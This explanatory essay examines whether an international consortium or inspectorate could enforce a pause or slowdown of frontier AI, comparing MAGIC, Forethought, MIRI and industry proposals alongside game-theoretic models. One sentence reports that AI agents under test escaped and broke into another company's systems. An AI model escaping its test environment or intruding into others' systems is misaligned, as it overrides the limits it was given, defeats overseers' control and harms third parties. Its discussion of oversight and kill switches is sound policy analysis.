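# Whether an international research consortium could enforce a pause or slowdown of frontier AI development

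## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American, compete to develop these systems. Some researchers have proposed that governments should instead set up one international body to carry out the most advanced AI research, and should forbid that research everywhere else. Part of the appeal is that a body with no rivals could pause or slow down without being overtaken. But the states and companies that would have to give up their own research are rivals now, and it is not obvious that they would obey the ban, or that anyone would notice in time if they did not.

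The question was fairly academic until 2026. In July of that year, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among the people who build these systems that progress may soon have to slow, and that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both do better by cooperating, yet each has a reason to defect. Here, everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down together, but a laboratory or country that slows down by itself may lose. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said that development needs to slow. It listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump as obstacles.

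### How companies make a frontier model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical ingredients of AI into data, algorithms and compute, which skilled people put together. Much of the data is text and images from the internet. The algorithms are the methods and code that determine what a computer does with the data. Compute is the calculation itself, which specialised chips carry out. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The product is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, the chips repeatedly process the data and adjust the weights until the network performs well.

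Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress increasingly comes from work done after pretraining, although larger pretraining runs still help. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss a growing part of what makes models better.

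All this happens in data centres, which are large buildings full of chips. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the biggest, an Amazon site at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company announcements. According to its *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

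Compute is the input to AI that governments can most easily control. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters of chips are easy to detect, that sellers can withhold chips, that the computation chips perform can be measured, and that a few firms dominate the key steps in making them. Many proposals for restricting AI therefore rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

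This has two weaknesses. One is that the size of a data centre does not reveal its use, since a company can run many different jobs in the same building. The other is that algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose the compute needed halved every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years from now, an eighth as much, and might fall below a threshold that once covered it.

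The people matter as well, and their role is changing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides their work into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). AI systems now do a good deal of both, which is called automated AI research. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

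Choosing what to work on was harder for the models, at least in the spring of 2026. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, asked various models for the next step, and had another copy of Claude judge the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic has since begun to publish regular figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the compute is used.

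If AI systems came to do the choosing as well, they could design and build their own successors, and each generation might produce the next one faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Progress could become too fast for people to oversee, which is the main reason laboratory staff now give for wanting a way to slow development. Recursive self-improvement would also make it easier to hide cheating on a pause, because a secret project would still need chips but would have hardly any staff who might reveal it.

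### A joint laboratory and a ban

A pause is a halt to a specified kind of AI training or research, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A slowdown is a deliberate limit on how fast frontier capabilities advance, which its advocates in 2026 call "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have, and states explicitly that it does not mean halting training. A pause is probably easier to police, since any forbidden training run breaks it, while a slowdown requires someone to decide how fast is too fast.

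A consortium is an international body that itself carries out or directs frontier AI research for its members. Founding one does not restrict anybody. If thirty governments built a joint laboratory with half a million chips, they would add a competitor, but a company with its own data centre could still legally train a larger model. To restrict the company, each member government must also prohibit such training outside the laboratory and enforce the prohibition. A consortium whose members do this is an exclusive consortium.

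Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the clearest model of such a consortium in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A single institution would be the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else. The paper compares this institution with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. The comparison is of limited help because ITER's cost and complexity keep others from building a second one without any ban, while several companies already own the expensive equipment that AI requires. By the summer of 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI each owned a site with the computing power of more than half a million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of measurement. An AI consortium would therefore have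 to get its exclusivity from law, but the paper expressly sets aside both the political feasibility of the moratorium and the legislation that would enforce it.

Governments could also adopt the ban without the joint laboratory and leave compliance checks to an inspectorate, an international body that does no frontier research, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Hausenloy and colleagues think that checking finished models is not enough, because a system could acquire dangerous abilities during training, so they want constant central oversight of the training itself. This is a reason to inspect earlier, but it supports a joint laboratory only if inspectors could not get the same access to laboratories run by others.

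### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

The best-known early call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and signed by 31,810 people. The signatories called on all laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

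The pause did not happen, and three years later Bengio and colleagues reported that developers were still training larger models. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause when the means of verifying one hardly existed. Their letter listed the tracking of large pools of compute among the things that governments and developers still had to build. Amodei says he saw little sense in a pause at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, so the extra months would have been wasted. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His argument concerns whether a pause would be useful, not whether it could be enforced.

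The Future of Life Institute went further in 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures by the institute's count. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely, and strong public support for it.

In 2026 calls for a slowdown or pause began to come from inside the industry. Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and that it expected to do so if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had over 1,200 signatures within a day or so and later reached 1,386. Signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind,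 and the chief executive of Anthropic. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from the test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident alarmed many people inside and outside the laboratories.

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its reasons are that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone.

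Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. The statement sets no limit, date or penalty, and it does not propose a joint laboratory or a ban on research outside one. Some signatories would go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the proposal works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make matters worse.

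More specific plans followed in the autumn. In September, Amodei proposed a plan that starts with outside evaluators inside each company and ends with an attempt at global coordination. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Earlier in November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's proposal on 4 December with figures on Anthropic's models and an offer to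 work on shared measures. These plans leave frontier research with the companies that do it now. An exclusive consortium would take it away from them, which is a much larger demand, and people who have come to support pacing do not necessarily support that.

### Five conditions

For an exclusive consortium to make a pause or slowdown hold, five things would have to be true.

1. Governments can define the restricted work. "More powerful than GPT-4" will not do as a legal rule, because it names a product rather than a quantity, and nobody knows for certain how powerful a system will be before training it.

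2. Other parties can see violations. Verification is the general word for the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Anthropic considers this much harder for AI than for earlier weapons, since a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo and its inputs have many innocent uses.

3. The parties can answer rule-breaking in time. Detection time runs from the start of a violation to the moment when others are confident of it. Breakout time is how long the violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. Detection time plus the time it takes to respond has to be shorter than breakout time. If detection takes five months, agreement on a response takes three, and breakout takes six, the response comes two months too late.

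4. The necessary parties join. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. At a minimum that means the United States and China. A state that stays outside has not agreed to any ban, and if it has enough chips it can take the lead while the members wait.

5. The consortium restrains itself. A ban removes its competitors, but it would still have the chips, the researchers, and member governments that are impatient for results. Hausenloy and colleagues say that their institution would stop building whenever it could not prove a system safe. That is a promise about its own conduct, and with all other frontier research forbidden there might be few people left outside who were able to check it. An inspectorate would not have this particular problem, since it would have no frontier research of its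 own to stop.

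## How a consortium would gain exclusive control of frontier research

The 2023 paper "Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)" is still the fullest account of how one institution could become the only place where frontier research happens. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, first imposing moratoria at home. A treaty would then join these national bans and create the institution, so the bans would be in force for some time before there was a joint laboratory.

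### MAGIC, step by step

Within each country, the ban would work mainly through cloud providers. Governments would order them to block any training run above a set amount of compute, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP. Developers who crossed a lower threshold would have to report their training runs and accept audits. Hausenloy and colleagues think governments would need no new monitoring system at home, because cloud providers already track the size of their customers' training runs. That was a fair assumption in 2023, when almost every AI company worked with a cloud provider. It is less reasonable now that developers such as Meta and SpaceXAI own some of the world's largest data centres, because they would have to block their own training runs.

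Member states would check one another's enforcement. In the longer run, they would also have to control chips by keeping a directory of them and refusing to export chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

The permitted research would move to a single guarded site in a neutral country. The paper suggests somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. The site's computers would not be connected to the internet. Scientists would pass strict background checks, have access only to their own part of the research, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison if they leaked secrets. They could not take similar jobs after leaving. The paper also allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, since AI researchers do not need to be in the same building, but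 a network would be harder to secure.

Researchers at the site would start with models about as capable as the largest existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They would look for designs whose workings people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. Once they had a model that matched existing capabilities and could prove it was safe, they would slowly move on to more capable ones. They would also vet their findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states, because safety research can have dangerous by-products. For example, a method for getting the same performance from a smaller model would make the largest models much more powerful if someone applied it to them.

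Members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to come from specialised systems for science and medicine, whose results cost almost nothing to share with other countries. Much later, safe general-purpose systems might automate a large part of the economy, and members would divide the gains. A state could receive these benefits without access to the research, so many states could join the ban even if only a few belonged to the laboratory.

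The restrictions would apply only above a set amount of compute. Companies working on narrow AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, would carry on as before unless a model was large enough to exceed that limit.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a larger role for MAGIC. Only MAGIC could train models above the highest threshold. In a band below it, companies could train models if they first presented positive evidence of safety to MAGIC or to a regulator it had certified. Regulators would also have a "kill switch", a system of monitoring, alarms and orders for quickly halting training or withdrawing a model from use, and would hold regular drills to measure how long this took. MAGIC would therefore run a laboratory, regulate other laboratories and handle emergencies. This creates a conflict of interest, because it would be judging applications from the only companies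 that might one day compete with it.

The 2023 proposal sets aside the politics and legislation of the ban and contains no voting procedure. The laboratory is its most detailed part, but enforcement would depend on the other parts.

### Consortia that rely on a lead, or on chips

A consortium could gain exclusive control of frontier research without starting from a ban. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI" that a few companies and countries would start and others would join. The partners would first build chips and data centres that are very hard to break into, then pool their safety research and agree on how to proceed to more capable systems. Only after that would they combine their computing power and secret methods to build AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute versions of it around the world.

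No participant would have to take a large risk at the start. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match that, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. The partners could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. Frontier research outside the project would be legal at first and perhaps permanently. The size of the project's lead would hold rivals back, since a small laboratory could not catch up even if it ignored safety completely.

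Brundage accepts that the project could slow down only for as long as the companies and countries outside it allowed. If it had an eighteen-month lead, it could stop for less than eighteen months. Such a project could choose to pause its own work, but it could not enforce a pause on anyone else.

A consortium could also gain exclusive control through the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would eventually absorb the remaining developers. Chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership, in place of a government ban on private frontier training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly suggests that a project under a single government might, in practice, ban such training by taking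 up the necessary computing resources. Restricting chip sales seems easier to enforce than a law against training, because only a few firms make the chips. However, it would not affect the chips that companies already have, which would remain useful for years.

The plan with the best political prospects in Europe would not exclude anyone else from frontier research. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. The paper compares this with the $80 billion Microsoft intended to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. A board of member states would control the laboratory, and two boards of independent experts would oversee its mission and its decisions to scale up and release systems. The main motive is that Europe has fallen behind, and CFG wants the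 laboratory to be able to work on the most advanced systems one day. The laboratory would therefore be one more developer that had to agree to a pause.

### Forethought's project and the MIRI draft

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes voting shares and a draft treaty, which MAGIC lacks. The research group presents it as a tentative note, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded to run communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later.

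Members would ban frontier training outside the project, though the draft treaty would let a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved it and confirmed that the model would not learn to automate AI research in any significant way. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Non-members that trained nothing above the limit would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI.

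*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting AI development without setting up a joint laboratory. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft agreement would prohibit large training runs and restrict research into better methods, possibly for decades, with inspectors to verify both. A development project under global monitoring is only one of several conditions that governments might set for lifting the restrictions.

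An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also treats a global project as a way out of restrictions. The project could shift effort from capabilities to safety as its members saw fit, while everyone else remained under the original limits.

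### What the companies have proposed

Company leaders have moved towards supporting international bodies in 2026, but not towards giving up their laboratories. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that an interviewer at Davos in January asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had always dreamed of the developers collaborating scientifically as AGI approached.

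*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published on 8 June, calls for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts, partly to make joint action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". It also lists an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and warns against a future "where a small number of institutions control most of the capability", a description that would fit an exclusive consortium. Nine days later, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules and* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards.

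Altman proposed a version of this in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum of government representatives, technical experts and others that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give access to the technology to nations and companies that follow the rules. Altman thinks it could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre. The offer of access gives countries without frontier models some reason to follow the rules, but not companies that build them.

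The proposals made in September were no stricter. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that the three companies were exploring an industry self-regulator modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. On 21 September OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards, which would extend to recursive self-improvement (The News International, *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts to*, 2026). Altman was to brief the UN Security Council a few days later (Constantin, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, 2026). Such standards could become the content of a later restriction, but they do not take frontier research away from any laboratory.

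| Design | Who does frontier research | Who is forbidden to | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | The consortium, at one secure site | Everyone else in member states | Member states, with no stated voting rule | Member states check one another; cloud providers block large runs |
| CERN for AI | A growing group of companies and countries | Nobody at first | Unsettled; governments, the public and perhaps people chosen by lot | Partners test one another's models; intelligence services watch outsiders |
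| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Companies under contract to the project | Members, above a compute limit, unless the project approves | Member states, in proportion to investment; the US has 52% | The project; founding members also hold kill switches |
| European laboratory | The laboratory, alongside existing companies | Nobody | A board of member states | Two boards of independent experts |
| US-led forum (July 2026) | Existing companies | Nobody; rule-breakers may lose access to the technology | Unspecified | Impartial experts, with enforcement left open |
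| MIRI draft (2025) | Nobody above the limit; possibly a joint project later | Everyone | The US and China, by consensus | A technical body, and the US and China separately |

### What the laboratory adds to the ban

A pause could work without a laboratory if governments adopted the ban and the inspections, roughly as the MIRI draft provides. A laboratory could still make the ban easier to accept, and perhaps easier to maintain for a long time.

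A consortium would gain control partly by pooling talent. Brundage observes that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each currently help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Bringing such people together should produce better safety work. It would also make it harder for anyone planning a secret project to hire skilled people, though this effect will fade as AI systems do more of the research.

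Sharing the benefits gives states a reason to join, but it doesn't require a joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Altman's forum would offer access to models that private companies had built. The laboratory has an advantage only if the benefits depend on new research, and those benefits would stop during a pause.

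A joint project could also weaken the motive to cheat. A state that owns part of the only frontier project has less to fear from it and less to gain from a rival one. The size of this effect depends on whether the state trusts the project to treat it fairly, and a member with no access to the research would have little way to check.

Working side by side also lets scientists from rival countries see what their colleagues are doing, which is more reassuring than a report. MAGIC's security rules would undo much of this effect, because its scientists would work in compartments and its management would decide which results researchers from member states may see. Brundage argues instead that the project should keep model weights secret and be open about nearly everything else, because a secretive project would make outsiders race harder. He also wants to divide up knowledge of the algorithms so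 that no single defector could take all of it, but admits that too much of this might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

None of these things reveals what is happening in a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. To learn that, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and be able to find out what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines countries agreeing to slow down after an AI system has caused hundreds of deaths, and concludes that even then each side would need verification to be sure the other was complying. Scientists at a joint laboratory could advise the inspectors on what to look for, but could not replace them.

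The consortium's laboratory is more useful in a slowdown than in a pause. During a pause nobody does frontier training, so the laboratory could only study existing models. During a slowdown, frontier training continues at a controlled pace, and enforcement is easier if only the consortium does it. Any frontier run elsewhere is then a violation, with little to dispute once inspectors find it. If five licensed companies continued instead, inspectors would have to decide whether each company's latest run was within the limits.

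### Whether an inspectorate would do better

An inspectorate could begin work sooner than a consortium and would require less of everyone. Companies would keep their staff, data centres and profits, but would have to accept limits and inspections. Merging several fierce competitors into one organisation is much harder than founding a new agency to monitor them. Chatham House, the British policy institute, points out that large scientific collaborations tend to run late and over budget. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers, for example, worked for a decade on CERN's largest machine. The institute adds that an AI laboratory could grow faster, because its owners can install chips in stages. Even so, if the danger is a few years away, a consortium that needs a treaty, a site, a staff and half a million chips may not be ready in time.

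Exempting anyone from a compute limit is also inconsistent with the reason for the limit, which is that nobody knows how to train more powerful systems safely. International control does not change that, so if models just above the limit are dangerous, they are still dangerous when the consortium trains them. Countries will ask why their own laboratories may not train these models if they are safe.

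Supporters of a consortium can answer part of this objection. The risk of an accident depends on how many people attempt the work, how rushed they are, and whether they stop at the first bad sign. One careful project might make one attempt where five competing companies would make twenty. MAGIC would also begin with models no more capable than existing ones. These are reasons to expect a lower risk per year, but they fall well short of showing that the exempt work is safe.

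Hausenloy and colleagues worry that inspectors would arrive only after training. The MIRI draft addresses this worry too: inspectors would have to approve any sizeable training run before it began, and the technical body could order a halt partway through. Miotti's middle band of licensed companies works on a similar principle.

Competition is a better argument for the consortium. Under an inspectorate, several companies would still be competing under the same limit, each with investors to satisfy and each looking for gaps in the rules. A consortium would end that competition, at least among its members. Inspectors would also need to understand the newest methods, which is difficult for people who do no frontier research. Chatham House raises this problem about a public institute that depended on companies for information. Such an institute would learn of developments late, and good researchers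 might not want to work there. Laws that forced companies to share information would reduce the delay but probably wouldn't help with recruitment.

For a pause, an inspectorate looks like a better choice than a joint laboratory. It provides the inspections a pause depends on, can start earlier, and has no frontier project of its own to protect. The choice is less clear for a slowdown over many years, because somebody has to do the permitted research and rival companies are poorly suited to it. This suggests starting with restrictions and inspectors, and adding a joint laboratory only once they are working. Both the MIRI draft and the original MAGIC paper begin with the ban, but they differ on how soon the laboratory should follow.

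### Whether the consortium would stop itself

Members who paid to build the laboratory would want something in return. Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far ahead of everyone else. It estimates that even without the project, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Members would hold shares and receive profits, which would bring in money and commitment but also give every member's treasury a reason to oppose a halt. Forethought accepts that the plan would speed up AI development at first. It considers this a good trade for the ability to stop and start later, when even a few months could be very valuable. It would be a bad trade if members were no more willing to stop later than at the start.

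Brundage is more hopeful. He thinks a project without close rivals could slow down much more easily, and that its engineers and computers could work on useful applications until the safety researchers were ready for the next step. That would probably satisfy members who had joined for medicine or economic growth, but it would do less for a member concerned mainly with military advantage.

In Forethought's scheme, a simple majority settles ordinary questions, and the United States has 52% of the votes. Major decisions, including those on releasing models, choosing their values and enforcing the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any enforcement decision by itself, including one against itself. Starting a larger training run is not listed as a major decision, so American votes alone might be enough to approve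 one, subject to a safety policy set by two-thirds of the votes.

The smaller members could also have less power than the United States' 52% share suggests. Companies can buy up to 23% of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought all of that, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The founders' separate consent would then be the only check on it, and the draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement. Forethought defends the American majority on the grounds that the United States would not join on much worse terms, and that the likely alternative is a project it controls completely.

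CERN gives each member state one vote, and its council decides by simple majority. Chatham House thinks this prevents any one country from abusing its position. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting equal votes on frontier AI. Equal votes would not guarantee restraint, because a majority that wanted results could outvote a worried minority.

Under the MIRI draft, which requires consensus, the existing rules stay in force when members disagree, so neither the United States nor China could lift the ban without the other. This protects a pause very well against a member that grows impatient, but it also lets either country block tighter rules. The head of the technical body may lower a compute limit immediately if there is a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Since better algorithms make a fixed limit less effective every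 year, a member could weaken the agreement by refusing to update it.

Brundage worries that a member could vote to slow the project while secretly catching up. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen by lot, who would have no rival project to favour. For a consortium meant to restrain development, though, mistakenly delaying is less harmful than mistakenly proceeding. The simplest safeguard would be to require a large majority for each step to a more capable model and to let a minority halt a step already under way. Forethought's kill switches, which the leaders of all the founding countries could use, would partly provide this safeguard. Inspectors would then deal with any secret project.

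The consortium would also need a way to decide when the next step is safe enough. MAGIC's standard is proof of safety, which nobody can currently provide for a large neural network. This would keep the consortium at the capabilities of existing models for a very long time, unless "proof" meant whatever its own scientists found convincing. Miotti criticises AI companies for judging for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Their voluntary policies also let them abandon their commitments if a competitor seems more dangerous. A consortium with no competitors could not use that excuse, which is an improvement, but it would still be judging its own safety unless a separate body could refuse permission to proceed. Brundage would set the acceptable level of risk publicly in advance, perhaps at a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and test at fixed intervals as compute increased. That limit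 would constrain the consortium only if people could estimate such small probabilities, which they currently cannot.

A single site would be the most valuable target for espionage in the world. A thief who copied the model would get frontier capabilities without a training run, so a ban on training would not cover the theft. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and whose nature the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946. Soviet intelligence, however, had sources inside the project. Forethought would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could use them. This depends on whether engineers can make the scheme work. Forethought also concedes that a project with more countries may be harder to secure.

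However, the present situation is hardly safe. Several companies hold frontier models, and one site is easier to guard well than several. Brundage also notes that the only secure AI data centres are small, so he would finish most of the security work before members combined their methods. That order seems right, but it would delay the project further.

The last worry is that a consortium could concentrate power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes going from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a global project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that a centralised project with too little caution or security could do more damage than the status quo.

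Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that one to ten people might control superintelligence if things continue as they are, whereas their agreement would prevent anyone from building it until better institutions existed. This is a good defence of a ban, but it does not cover a consortium that goes on to build superintelligence, because somebody would then control it.

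Brundage thinks members could keep the machines in one place and spread the authority over them, as governments do with electricity companies that have a local monopoly. Forethought argues that democracies that fear being dominated by one another will insist on checks, and that half the computing power would be outside the United States. But the other half would be inside it, and the company that does the work might be too. Police can enforce a regulator's orders against an electricity company. If the American government took over the data centres on its own territory, its partners would have to rely on their kill switches and their pieces of the encrypted weights, which would protect them only if nobody had already found a way around both.

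## Why rival states and companies would keep or break a slowdown

No police force could make the United States or China honour a ban on frontier research. Each would comply only while it preferred compliance to cheating. A government can fine a company or shut it down, but has little reason to if it wants its own companies to win. Whether a slowdown holds therefore depends mostly on what governments expect to gain and lose by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which of these expectations matter and how much, but not what they are. The payoffs below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

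### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. In each cell of the table, the first number is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State 1 races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever State 2 does, State 1 does better by racing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if State 2 holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if State 2 races. State 2 is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises do not help, because each state would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

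Now suppose both governments believe that a reckless race could easily end in disaster, so even winning it is worth only 2.

| Stag hunt | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| State 1 races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they work together, but who may each run off after a hare. State 1 now wants to hold back if State 2 does, but it still wants to race if State 2 races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone.

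In a stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is trust. If State 1 believes State 2 will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q exceeds one half. If mutual racing were worth only 0.2, restraint would be better when q exceeded one sixth. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence has the structure of a stag hunt, and that verification could therefore make cooperation possible even if it were far from perfect.

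Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out which beliefs turn one game into the other. In their model, the country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates at the expense of safety, both bear a cost c. When both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. When only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, and mutual restraint is stable when

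c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Governments are then in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the harm from a reckless race at 1, and in a stag hunt if they put it at 4. Which game they are in depends on how dangerous they think haste is, how much better they think it is to be first than second, and how much they think haste improves the odds. Both governments have to hold the cautious view, because if one thinks the danger is slight, it will race, and the other's best reply is to race as well.

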